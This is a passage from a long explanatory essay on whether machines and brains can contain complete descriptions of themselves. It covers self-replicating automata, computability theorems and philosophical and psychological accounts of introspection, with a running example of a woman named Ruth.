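He also saw a limit to the comparison. He thought a gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to build. For example, a gene for a protein gives the order in which the cell should join small molecules called amino acids. It does not describe how the finished chain will fold, which depends on the laws of chemistry and on conditions in the cell. The genome does contain instructions for the parts of ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. But a cell can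 follow those instructions only if it already has working ribosomes, which it gets from its parent cell.

Hickinbotham and Stepney, in *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation*, use "physics" to mean whatever in the system the genome relies on but doesn't describe. They consider this omission useful, because a description that can take the physics for granted doesn't need an endless series of further descriptions. Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, follows the physicist Howard Pattee in distinguishing the description from the physics by their relation to time. A DNA sequence stays the same however slowly the cell reads it, whereas the reactions that build and run the cell depend on how fast they go. Cariani adds that organisms constantly exchange materials with their surroundings, so their independence is always partial.

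Nearly every cell in Ruth's brain contains her genome, so her brain has always contained a partial description of how to build a brain. She has learned nothing about her brain from this description, because her cells use it without it entering her reasoning. She would learn more by reading the sequence in a laboratory, but she still wouldn't learn which synapses changed when she met Daniel.

### Machines that inspect themselves

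In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for starting with a blueprint. He complained that studying the brain is more like studying an enemy's machine, without a blueprint or certainty about its purpose.

Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, proved that an idealised machine can obtain a complete description of its structure by inspecting itself, and can store in only part of itself enough information to recover that description. He also designed a machine that reproduces without starting with a description, refuting von Neumann's guess that this was impossible.

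Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe one of Laing's designs. The machine first builds several helpers, including an analyser that moves along the original machine and identifies each basic part in turn, so it never has to examine the whole machine at once. A second helper uses the results to direct the building of a device that writes out a description of the original machine. The machine then dismantles this device and the helpers, builds a copy of itself from the description, and destroys the description. The description leaves out the helpers, which are gone before the copying begins.

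Inspection can reveal changes that a built-in description misses. Suppose a programmer adds the comment `# new` to the end of the one-line program above but leaves the template alone. The program still prints the old line, which no longer matches the program. The template is the same with or without the comment, so the program cannot use it to tell the two cases apart. This is a very small instance of Breuer's argument about observers. The original program described itself correctly only because its author had made the template match the rest of the line. A machine that inspected its own parts, like Laing's, would find the addition.

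According to Freitas and Merkle, self-inspection becomes harder as machines grow more complex, and harder again when the machine cannot stay still. Sensors may also be unable to reach the inside of a solid object, where most of its parts are. The few working examples are simple. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a transistor circuit from LEGO parts that holds no instructions for its own construction. A robot observes the circuit's layout and feeds this information into the circuit, which then directs the robot to build a replica.

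Ruth's brain presents all these difficulties because it is extremely complex, can't stop working while she examines it, and has no sense organs pointed at its synapses. She would do better to imitate the imaginary robot in *Machine Self-Reference*, a web page by the computer scientist John Case. The robot has a transparent front, so it can read its own program in a mirror and copy it onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot does not need to contain an endless series of copies. A brain scan is the nearest thing Ruth has to this mirror, though it shows far less.

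### Text, state and behaviour

All these machines are counterexamples to the claim that a system can never contain a complete description of how it is organised. They do not contradict Breuer's theorem, because it is about states. A program's state includes the contents of its memory and the point it has reached in its instructions, and it changes at every step while the program's text stays the same. For example, a program that counts upwards has the same short text at seven and at seven billion, but the number stored in its memory is different.

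A deterministic program could still use its text to calculate its own state by simulating itself from the beginning, because its text, its input and the number of steps it has taken together determine that state. But simulating a step usually takes the program several steps, so by the time it has calculated one state, it is already in another. For Ruth, the input would include everything that has affected her brain since before she was born.

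A program also cannot always work out from its text what it will do. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) summarises a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953: "any non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable." A semantic property concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

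Kleene's theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever print "Daniel". If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is yes, the program stops without printing anything, and if the answer is no, it prints "Daniel". The checker is therefore wrong about this program, just as any forecast of Ruth's drink order is wrong if she hears it and is determined to order the other drink.

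Rice's theorem leaves room for a good deal of self-knowledge. It rules out a general method for deciding how every program behaves, but anyone can prove what a simple one-line program prints, and a program could carry out such a proof about itself. The theorem limits outside observers as much as it limits the program. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that no general method can decide whether a change a program makes to its own code is an improvement.

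A different limit is that an idealised machine cannot know both exactly which program generates its knowledge and that everything it knows is true. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, considers a machine that knows arithmetic, can reason about its own knowledge, and knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Suppose this machine knew both things. Using Gödel's method, it could construct an arithmetical sentence *G* that amounts to "that program never produces *G*", or, for this machine, "I do not know *G*". If the machine knew *G*, then *G* would be true, so the machine would not know *G*. So the machine does not know *G*, which makes *G* true. But the machine can go through this same reasoning, so it does know *G*, which is a contradiction.

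One of the two assumptions must therefore be dropped. T. J. Carlson had proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that some program generates its knowledge, as long as it doesn't know which program. Alexander used Kleene's theorem to construct a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful. This limit need not matter much for Ruth, because she does not know everything that follows from what she knows, and she could accept an accurate account of her brain without being certain that all her beliefs are true. Like the theorem Fields, Glazebrook and Levin proved about self-testing, the result allows a system to have a correct description of itself but limits what the system can certify.

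### What lies beneath the program

The one-line program prints the same thing on a laptop as on a phone, even though their chips differ. Its text therefore doesn't indicate which chip is running it. The text also leaves out the interpreter, the program that reads Python instructions and carries them out. The line contains the symbol `%r` but doesn't describe how a computer replaces that symbol when the program runs.

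Computer scientists have tried to give programs some access to this layer through computational reflection, which uses the causally connected kind of self-representation that Maes requires. Hickinbotham and Stepney describe two ways to do this. In one, declarative reflection, the interpreter gives the program selected measurements, such as how much time and memory it has used. The program can detect that it is running slowly, but it may not have enough information to find out why. Ruth was in much the same position when she felt that she knew Daniel's name but couldn't tell what was keeping her from recalling it.

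The other way is procedural reflection, which the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed in the early 1980s. The program has a working model of its own interpreter, which it can use to examine and change how it is running. But the interpreter is also a program, so it needs an interpreter of its own. To have access to everything that runs it, the program would also need a model of this second interpreter, then of a third, and so on without end. This is Royce's problem again, with interpreters in place of maps. In practice, programmers let each level represent only part of the system and stop adding levels when another would be no use.

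Smith also defined "reflective" more strictly. Maes explains that much of what a representation means depends on circumstances it leaves out, such as who is using it, where and when. Smith called a system reflective only if it could take such circumstances into account when reasoning about itself. Nobody had built such a system when Maes was writing in 1987.

Even an endless tower would not include the chip, because every level of the tower is a program, and a chip is a physical object that runs programs by switching voltages. A program can get information about its chip in other ways, such as by getting the model number from the operating system, reading a temperature sensor, or searching a manual that an engineer has stored on the computer. These methods are more like Ruth's brain scan and her neuroscience course than like introspection.

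Von Neumann's and Laing's machines come closer to describing their own substrate, since their descriptions list physical parts. But the lists stop at parts the designer chose to treat as elementary. A description can give such a part's kind and position without explaining how it works, because the builder only has to pick one out of the reservoir. A designer could choose smaller parts, even atoms, but the description would then leave out how atoms work.

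If neurons and synapses counted as the elementary parts of a brain, nothing in these constructions would rule out a brain containing a complete description of its own wiring. The brain would need a way to inspect that wiring, and the description would have to be short enough to leave room for everything else the brain does. Nobody knows whether a human brain's wiring has a description that short. Such a brain could still list every synapse without representing glutamate or the flow of sodium. It would have to learn about those as Ruth does, from people who have done the experiments.

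## The view that the mind's model of itself leaves out its machinery

Brains represent themselves. Ruth felt that Daniel's name was somewhere in her memory, and she can tell with her eyes shut whether her knees are bent. Neither representation contains anything about neurons. The arguments about storage explain why a self-model has to leave something out, but not why it leaves out neurons rather than knees. Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to explain this, and psychologists have tested how much people can say about the causes of their own thoughts and choices.

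### Metzinger's transparent self-model

Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, uses "self-model" only for an integrated model of the whole system. A person's conscious self-model includes their bodily sensations, their mood and whatever they notice of their own thinking. Metzinger holds that no selves exist beyond such models, and that what people call the self is the content of a self-model that its user cannot recognise as a model.

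The theory relies on a distinction between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its carrier, the physical thing that does the representing. When Ruth looks at a book, the content is the book and the carrier is a pattern of activity in her brain, which is not shaped like a book. In *Dretske on transparency*, Metzinger (2019) calls a conscious state transparent when introspection reaches its content but not its carrier, as someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. The earlier article calls a conscious representation **transparent** to the extent that its user cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that led to it, and opaque to the extent that she can.

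Seeing is usually fully transparent, whereas deliberate reasoning is opaque, because Ruth can tell that she is putting the argument together and might be getting it wrong. Emotions can change from one to the other. If Ruth trusts a colleague, she simply finds him trustworthy, but if he then lets her down, she may notice that her trust was a state of her own and that it misrepresented him.

Metzinger's other term, **autoepistemic closure**, refers to a built-in blind spot in people's self-knowledge. He first describes it as an inability, in ordinary waking life, to realise that the contents of experience are partly the brain's own construction. Taken literally, that would be false of anyone who has read his work. He later narrows the definition to a limit on attention. People cannot attend to most of the processes that generate their experience, but they can still acquire theoretical knowledge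 of them, so closure doesn't stop Ruth from learning neuroscience. He contrasts this with the philosopher Colin McGinn's view that human minds may be unable to grasp the right theory. Metzinger also says that the opaque parts of the human self-model violate closure, and that he could not have written the article without them.

Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, offers two hypotheses about why the mind's model of itself leaves out its machinery. One is that the brain activates the relevant representations so quickly and reliably that slower self-monitoring processes cannot detect them being built. The other is that natural selection never favoured detecting this, because an animal needs to know that a wolf is nearby but gains nothing from knowing that a wolf-representation is active in its brain.

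He has also suggested that transparency prevents an endless regress, like that of Royce's map, in which a system represents itself representing itself. A transparent self-model ends the series because the system treats it as real and not as one more representation. This argument shows that the series must stop but not where, since a brain could stop it after representing some of its neurons. The wolf hypothesis better explains why neurons in particular are missing from the self-model, though it is hard to test.

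The self-model does receive some chemical information. According to Metzinger, the inputs that constantly anchor it include signals from the internal organs, the blood vessels and the brain regions that regulate blood chemistry. Thirst, for example, tracks the concentration of sodium in the blood. When Ruth's blood becomes too salty, she notices a dry mouth and a wish for water. People have always felt thirst without learning from it that sodium exists. In such cases the brain has the information and uses it, but in a form that does not identify it as chemistry.

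### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano attributes the omission to the purpose of a self-model. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) defines attention as a competition among signals in the brain. The winning signal becomes stronger and has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Engineers have found that a controller often works better if it contains a simple model of the thing it controls, and the brain seems to control the body using such a model, called the body schema. Women who wore tall feathered hats learned to get into cars without crushing the feathers, which suggests that the hat had become part of the schema. The schema leaves out the proteins in their muscles because the brain doesn't need to represent them to control movement.

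Graziano and Webb propose that the brain has a model of its own attention, which they call the attention schema. When Ruth attends to an apple, her brain represents the apple, Ruth herself, and a relation between the two that lets her think about the apple, remember it and reach for it. The schema leaves out the electrical pulses and the competition among signals, because representing them would not help to control attention. Graziano and Webb identify awareness with what this model depicts.

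Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, supports the theory with an argument about reports. If Ruth says that there is an apple in front of her, her brain must contain information about an apple, or her speech muscles could not have produced the sentence. If she says that she is conscious of the apple, her brain must likewise contain information that depicts her as conscious, though that information may be inaccurate. Graziano compares it to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The picture is a poor guide to the house, but the house is real, so he prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion.

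The theory predicts that people will describe awareness as something vague, roughly inside the head, that can take hold of things and has no physical parts. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) adds that a brain cannot discover by introspection that its claims about itself come from computations.

This confuses leaving something out of a model with representing it as absent. A street map that omits sewers does not show that the city has none. Metzinger, following Franz Brentano and Daniel Dennett, makes the same distinction. The absence of neurons from Ruth's model of her mind explains why she doesn't mention them, but not why anyone would insist that awareness is non-physical. For that, people must also mistake an incomplete model for a complete one. Some people may do so, but many others believe, without any sense of contradiction, that their awareness is something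 their brain does.

Graziano and Webb derive a more testable prediction from the schema's supposed function. If awareness is a model that helps control attention, attention should still occur without awareness but be harder to control. An experiment published in 1997 by the psychologist Peter McCormick fits this prediction. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and participants knew that the target would usually appear on the other side. When they noticed the cue, they shifted their attention to the other side. When the cue was too faint to notice, it drew their attention to its own side. This suggests that people control their attention better when they are aware of what draws it, but it does not show that awareness is a model or what such a model would omit.

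### A self-model that the brain learns

In Graziano's theory, the brain has a special-purpose model. People may instead learn about their own minds much as they learn about dogs. On this account, the cortex is always predicting what will come next and correcting its errors. A child soon learns to expect barking when the doorbell rings. But she also thinks of dogs when none is around, because she is frightened of one or misses her own. The cortex can predict those thoughts only by learning regularities in her own mind, such as that one thought crowds out another, or that wanting something tends to lead to looking for it. *Learning to be conscious* defends a related theory, in which the brain unconsciously learns to redescribe its own activity to itself. Engineers have trained artificial networks to predict their own internal activity, which is a simple version of the same task.

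The mind's model of itself leaves out neurons because the learning process keeps the distinctions that improve its predictions and receives no signals about individual synapses. The model can still be fairly accurate. For example, a person's sense that she cannot plan dinner and work out her taxes at the same time reflects a real limit on what her brain can do at once.

The model is less reliable over fractions of a second. If someone says "Daniel" to Ruth on a bad phone line, the opening sound could belong to "Dan", "Danish" or "Danielle", and her brain settles on one only after more sound arrives. Afterwards she remembers hearing the beginning of "Daniel" from the start, because her memory attaches the later interpretation to the earlier sound. This error hardly ever matters in ordinary life, so the brain doesn't learn to correct it.

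A self-model is also too small a part of the brain to predict everything the brain does. People may group whatever it cannot predict under "me" or "my will", and think of this as a source of decisions that has no parts. If so, their confidence that they have a simple inner self would come partly from the limits of what the self-model can predict.

All of these accounts predict that people will not report neurons, so that fact cannot decide between them, but their other predictions differ. Metzinger predicts that the feeling of being a self would vanish if the whole self-model became opaque. Graziano's theory implies that damage to the attention schema should impair both the control of attention and reports of awareness. If people learn their self-models, the models should vary considerably from person to person and change with practice. Some people who hear voices seem to experience their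 own inner speech as coming from someone else, and some meditators report states in which they had no sense of self. These reports fit both the learning account and Metzinger's. But as Metzinger points out, it is odd for someone to say she remembers having been in a selfless state.

### Mistaken reasons

Psychologists have mostly studied a different kind of self-knowledge, people's knowledge of why they thought or did something. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article is the best-known challenge to the idea that people have this knowledge. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by at a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the further right a pair was, the more people chose it (12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right). When asked for their reasons, people mentioned features such as the knit and the sheerness, and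 nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered supposedly unrelated questions. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several such sets, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they usually explained their answers in other ways, such as saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

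Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they usually apply general theories about why people behave as they do. As evidence, they reported that observers who only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. If this is right, people lack **privileged access** to the causes of their behaviour, meaning that they can't learn anything about these causes that an observer with the same behavioural evidence couldn't. Nisbett and Wilson accepted, however, that people know what they are attending to, what they are feeling, and much about their own past that nobody else knows.

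The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The pair on the right was chosen by 21, so position may have changed only about eight people's choices. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks also objected in 2014 that shoppers probably examine a row of goods one after another, and may stay with the latest one if each seems no worse than the last. A woman who did this would be right to deny that she chose the pair for its position. Her remark about the knit would be false of the stockings, which were all the same, but it might accurately describe the impression that led to her choice.

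In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by creating cases in which the reasons people gave could not be their original reasons for choosing. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

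The participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers also counted people who said afterwards they had suspected something. The rest of the time, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations sounded about as specific, emotional and certain as those for their real choices. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% later said they would notice such a trick. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

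When someone mentions earrings to explain why she picked a face that had none, she is making up a reason, and people can do this sincerely and without noticing. This doesn't show that they also make up their explanations on ordinary trials. A person might remember perfectly well why she chose the first few faces and improvise only when the faces have been secretly swapped. People may also miss a swap because they don't remember one stranger's face among thirty.

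People can even be wrong about whether they are having an experience. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, discusses Anton's syndrome, in which people who are blind because of brain damage insist that they can see. When a doctor extends his left hand to such a patient, she holds out her right, and she may describe a tie he isn't wearing or a window the room doesn't have. Scans show severe damage to the visual cortex. Pauen argues that the best explanation is that the patient has no visual experience and describes what people would normally expect to see. But a person's report can be right even when outside evidence seems to contradict it. Badly wounded people sometimes say they feel no pain, and there is good reason to believe them, because under extreme stress the spinal cord can block pain signals before they reach the brain.

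### When reports are accurate

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson by proposing that people can accurately report what they are attending to, or have only just attended to. If a researcher asks later, or asks why, people have to fill the gaps by inference. When Ruth multiplies 17 by 6 aloud, she can report the steps she goes through: six tens are 60, six sevens are 42, so the answer is 102. If someone asks how she knew that six sevens are 42, she can say only that it came to her, as "Daniel" did. By this standard, the stockings experimenters asked the wrong question, because they asked for the cause of a choice instead of the thoughts that had led up to it.

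Thinking aloud would be a poor method if it changed the thinking. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best examined whether it does in 2011 by combining 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. People who simply spoke their thoughts did about as well on their tasks as people who worked in silence. People who had to explain their thoughts performed differently, and often better, which suggests that explaining adds another mental process. The result for simple speaking counters the complaint that the method creates what it is meant to record, though it does not prove that what people say is true or complete.

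In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether better questions could protect people from choice blindness. They repeated the experiment with the faces, but after some choices a trained interviewer helped the participant relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what had happened, for example where the participant had looked first and what she had felt or said to herself, and avoided asking why she had chosen that face. With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. Petitmengin's team compared this with the earlier Swedish results, in which people had missed about 80% of swaps.

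The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance. The detection rate alone does not establish this, because the interview also gave participants more time to go over the face they preferred, and remembering that face better would be enough to notice a substitute. The result does show that the failures in the original experiment were not inevitable. It would be stronger evidence about decisions if the researchers could check participants' descriptions against an independent measure of how each person had chosen.

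Adam Morris and colleagues ran a check of this kind, published in 2025, using choices in which people weigh several features against each other. Suppose Ruth looks at 100 pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and distance from her office, and says which flat in each pair she prefers. If she keeps giving up space to save money, a statistical model fitted to her choices will give rent a large weight and size a small one. The researchers can then ask her how much each feature mattered and compare her answers with the model's weights. Morris and colleagues found that people were often accurate about the weights they had used and about their shortcuts, such as ignoring some features.

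This conflicts with the broadest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, but not with their experiments. Someone comparing flats attends to the rent, but the shoppers did not attend to the stockings' position as a reason for choosing a pair. Ericsson and Simon's account predicts accurate reports in the first case and poor ones in the second. It is harder to tell whether the accurate reports come from introspection. After 100 choices, Ruth might have noticed that she kept picking the cheaper flat, as a friend watching her could have. She would show privileged access only if her reports were more accurate than those of a friend who had seen the same choices.

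### Causes of a choice and events in a brain

These experiments all concern causes described in everyday or psychological terms, such as a position in a row, a pair of words, or a rent. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing that she had neurons. In Marr's terms, the experiments test knowledge of function and procedure but not of hardware. So neither choice blindness nor accurate reports about rents are evidence about whether introspection detects the brain's chemistry.

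History provides better evidence about whether introspection reveals the mind's physical machinery. Aristotle thought carefully about memory, perception and dreams, yet he believed that the heart was responsible for them and that the brain cooled the blood. He could hardly have made this mistake if introspection presented thoughts as events in the brain. People who now say that their dopamine is low learned the word from someone else, and they usually haven't had it measured. Even with expert help, Petitmengin's interviewees described feelings, images and inner speech rather than brain processes.

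A partial exception comes from experiments in the 1960s by the psychologist Joe Kamiya. He recorded people's brain waves and, whenever a bell rang, asked them to guess whether they had just been producing the alpha rhythm, a regular electrical oscillation of about ten cycles per second. He told them each time whether they were right. Some people who began at chance learned to guess correctly most of the time. They had apparently found that certain feelings, such as relaxed inattention, went with the rhythm. But they needed information from Kamiya's equipment to know that they were detecting an oscillation and how fast it was, since they could not have discovered either from those feelings alone.

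### Whether training could remove the omission

Metzinger claims that nobody can escape her model of reality just by thinking. Ruth may come to believe that her brain constructs her experience, but the book in her hands still will not look like a construction. Metzinger's own examples support this. In one, the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran treated a man named Philip, who had lost an arm but felt that it was still there and paralysed. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's good hand appeared where the missing hand would have been. Although Philip knew throughout that he had only one arm, he felt the missing hand move when he moved his good one, and felt it freeze again when he shut his eyes.

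Healthy people can experience similar effects. In an experiment that Metzinger helped to design, participants wore a headset that showed them their own backs, filmed from two metres behind, while an experimenter stroked their backs for a minute. When they saw each stroke as they felt it, they often felt as if the figure in front of them was their own body, although they all knew they were watching a video. The experimenters then blindfolded them, moved them, and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing. Participants who had seen and felt the strokes at the same time stopped closer to where the figure had seemed to be than they did when the strokes they saw lagged behind the ones they felt.

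Such cases show that belief alone does not make a model feel like a model, but other things can. A lucid dreamer realises during a dream that she is dreaming, and people can learn techniques that make this more likely. Someone looking at an ambiguous drawing of a cube can notice her own perception at work when the front face becomes the back. But these experiences reveal very little about the machinery behind them. The lucid dreamer discovers that the street around her is not real, but she does not discover which parts of her brain are producing it. According to Metzinger, she also still experiences herself as a real person who is having the dream.

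Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, argue that part of the self-model must stay transparent because people can never make their beliefs about their own current actions opaque. They treat the brain as a system that predicts its inputs and estimates how reliable its predictions are, and they equate introspective attention with adjusting those estimates. This adjustment is itself a mental action. The brain selects its actions using beliefs about what it is doing, and these beliefs already include expectations about reliability. To adjust its confidence in them, the brain would need further beliefs about that adjustment, then more beliefs about those, without end.

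Their conclusion depends on a particular mathematical theory of the brain, and other theories might describe introspective attention differently. But they give a good example of a limit that training seems unable to remove. Whenever people move their eyes quickly from one point to another, the brain suppresses the blur, and no amount of attention brings it back. Anyone can check this by looking from one eye to the other in a mirror. The eyes never seem to move, though a friend standing alongside can see them move, and a video would show it too.

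The accounts suggest different limits on what practice could add. If Graziano is right, Ruth's attention schema does not need to represent neurons, so a neuroscience course would change her beliefs about her awareness but not the schema on which her reports of it depend. If she learns her self-model by prediction, a new and steady source of information about her brain might become part of it. Kamiya's participants learned from such a source, although it tracked one rhythm produced by millions of cells, not any particular synapse. The philosopher Paul Churchland thought people could go much further and learn to introspect their brain states in the terms of neuroscience. Whether Kamiya's successful guessers had already begun to do this depends on whether the feeling they recognised was the brain activity itself or only something that accompanied it.

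## Whether introspection and neuroscience can describe the same thing

If the relaxed feeling that Kamiya's participants recognised was the alpha rhythm itself, they were observing their own brains, although they needed his equipment to find that out. If the feeling only accompanied the rhythm, they were observing something else and using it as a sign of the rhythm. Writers in this debate all accept that minds depend on brains. They disagree about whether "I'm sure I know his name" and a description of neurons firing can describe the same event, and whether anyone could ever understand how that is possible.

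### McGinn's missing property

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn says he thinks human beings will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He accepts that a person can learn about her own synapses, but he asks why activity in a brain comes with experience when activity in a kidney does not. He argues that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, must account for this, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle or a fact with no explanation. People don't accept either answer about how life arose from lifeless matter, and he sees no reason to accept one about consciousness.

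McGinn calls a mind **cognitively closed** to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks people are closed in the same way to the property that connects the brain to experience, except that they can tell that something needs explaining. This is nearly the reverse of Hayek's view that a brain could learn the principle on which it works but not all the details. McGinn doesn't deny that people can learn the details, but he thinks they can't learn the principle that connects those details to experience.

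McGinn considers each way we might come to know P and argues that it fails. Introspection shows Ruth her feeling of knowing, but not how the feeling depends on her brain, and he thinks more careful attention would not change this. Looking at her brain would not show the connection either. A surgeon can see its shape, colour and texture, and a microscope adds smaller things of the same sort. McGinn asks readers to imagine seeing any feature of a brain that would make it obvious why the brain is conscious, and he predicts that they will fail. He says that the senses present everything as laid out in space, and that no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain a feeling.

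Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, so he must also show that they could not infer what explains consciousness. He holds that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. They got the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining an ordinary object made much smaller. Extending what they observe in brains would give them only concepts of more things in space. He adds that inference would fail even without this limit, because scientists need only physical causes to explain their physical observations of a brain. Since those explanations never have to mention consciousness, they never have to include whatever explains it.

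McGinn also argues that people can't form a concept of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, so nobody could understand the part of a complete theory of how brains give rise to experience that covers bats. This may well rule out a fully general theory, but it does not affect Ruth's question, because she already has concepts of her own experiences.

### Objections to the step about inference

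The argument depends mostly on the claim about inference, which McGinn supports mainly with the example of molecules. Other concepts in physics fit the claim badly. A quantum superposition is not a smaller version of anything people have seen, and physicists arrived at the idea through mathematics. McGinn mentions quantum theory as a case where science goes beyond what people can perceive, and he suggests in a footnote that its more arcane parts may be only just within human understanding. He would answer that even these concepts explain physical observations, whereas P has to explain consciousness.

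That answer works only if researchers explain only physical observations. They also compare brain recordings with what people report and try to explain why the two match, such as why stimulating one spot leaves a person unable to find a word and stimulating another makes the hand tingle. A theory of those matches would have to mention experience. McGinn says that concepts drawn from introspection alone or neuroscience alone cannot connect the two, but he gives no argument that people could not form a new concept by studying both together.

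The history of science also counts against McGinn's view. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that people would never understand what solidity is, because their ideas of matter come from the senses. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong, but keeps the general lesson that human minds must have some limits. No doubt they do, but that doesn't show that consciousness is beyond those limits. McGinn calls the long record of failure on the problem suggestive but not conclusive.

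He also doubts that cleverer people would succeed. He writes that our descendants will stay baffled, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. But the physicists who proved Locke wrong also started from perception, so this reply depends on the same claim about inference that he uses it to defend.

The title of *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) points to another gap. Someone may be unable to picture a theory, or to feel satisfied by it, and still be able to state, test and use it. Many physicists are in this position with quantum mechanics. McGinn asks readers to imagine a visible property that would remove the mystery. This tests what people find satisfying, so it is weak evidence about which theories they could discover.

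McGinn considers a rival explanation of the mystery. On this explanation, people would stay puzzled even if they had a concept of P, because they know experience through introspection and the brain through perception, and no single faculty shows them both. He replies that nobody is puzzled by a connection between something they touch and something they see, and that people would stop wondering if God gave them P. The comparison with touch does not help him much. A person can feel the edge of a table and see the same edge because both senses give information about shape and position. By McGinn's own account, introspection presents nothing as spatial, so it does not share this information with sight.

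### One state under two kinds of concept

The philosopher David Papineau has developed **conceptual dualism**, a view close to this rival. As *The paradox of the self-studying brain* (Battaglia, Servajean and Friston, 2025) explains it, the view is that a conscious experience and a certain physical state of the brain are the same thing. People can think about it with phenomenal concepts, which they get by having experiences, or with physical concepts, which they get by observing and theorising. Because they have both kinds of concept, they suppose that the experience and the brain state are different things.

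On this view, Ruth's feeling of knowing was brain activity, not something brain activity produced. Asking how one produced the other would be like asking how the morning star produces the evening star, when both are Venus. There would be no link between them for McGinn's P to explain.

The comparison with Venus raises a difficulty, however, because people who learn that the two stars are one planet stop feeling that they must be different, while many people who have read a lot of neuroscience still feel this about pain and neurons. Papineau's explanation is that thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept involves calling up something a little like pain, whereas thinking about neurons doesn't hurt, so it is easy to conclude that the description in terms of neurons has left out the pain. But a description need not share the properties of the thing it describes, so a description of neurons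 can refer to pain without calling up anything like it.

This explains why experience and brain activity would seem distinct even if they were identical. It does not show that they are identical, and someone who thinks they are distinct can agree that people have two kinds of concept. The usual argument for identity is about causes. Ruth stalled for time because she felt she knew the name, yet physiologists expect physical causes in her brain and muscles to fully account for every movement of her lips. If the feeling is part of that brain activity, both explanations can be correct.

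If Papineau is right, Ruth has been observing her own brain processes all her life, but only in the sense that someone touching a warm radiator detects the motion of molecules, so she has learned nothing about neurons this way.

### The paradox of the self-studying brain

Battaglia and colleagues think this arrangement leads to a paradox. Suppose Ruth wonders whether Daniel is conscious. She can conclude from his behavior and brain scans that he perceives, plans and monitors his own thinking. She could measure her own height in the same way she measures his, but the researchers argue that she cannot measure her own brain as she measures his, so she cannot gather this kind of evidence about herself. Many philosophers hold the opposite view, that Ruth can be sure of her own consciousness and that no evidence could settle whether Daniel is conscious.

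The researchers reconcile these views by distinguishing a physical version of the hypothesis "she is conscious" from an introspective version. They hold that perception provides evidence only for the physical version and introspection only for the introspective one. If conceptual dualism is true, the two versions are the same hypothesis, so evidence for one should also be evidence for the other, but the researchers think it cannot be. They suggest that this is why some people think the "hard problem" of why brain activity comes with experience is separate from the "easy" problem of how the brain carries out the functions of consciousness.

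The two kinds of evidence are probably not as separate as this. Suppose detectives know a burglar only by his fingerprints and a man called Smith only by name. They can't connect a train ticket in Smith's name to the burglary until they have some reason to think Smith is the burglar, but then the ticket may be important. Regular matches between reports and recordings can likewise give us reason to think that both describe the same thing. Surgeons already rely on such matches. When a patient who is awake during brain surgery says she has lost a word, the surgeon treats her report as evidence about the tissue under the electrode.

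Battaglia and colleagues themselves recommend neurophenomenology, a method pioneered by the biologist Francisco Varela, in which researchers use careful descriptions of experience to interpret brain data and use brain data to refine the descriptions. The method would have little point if neither kind of evidence could support the other. Their position is easier to defend if they mean only that matching evidence cannot prove that an experience and a brain state are identical, since someone could always say that the two merely occur together.

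The argument that a brain cannot measure itself relies on the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. In the argument's two examples, a surgeon could not operate on her own motor cortex because she would lose the ability to move the scalpel, and nobody can hear the cells firing in their own auditory cortex.

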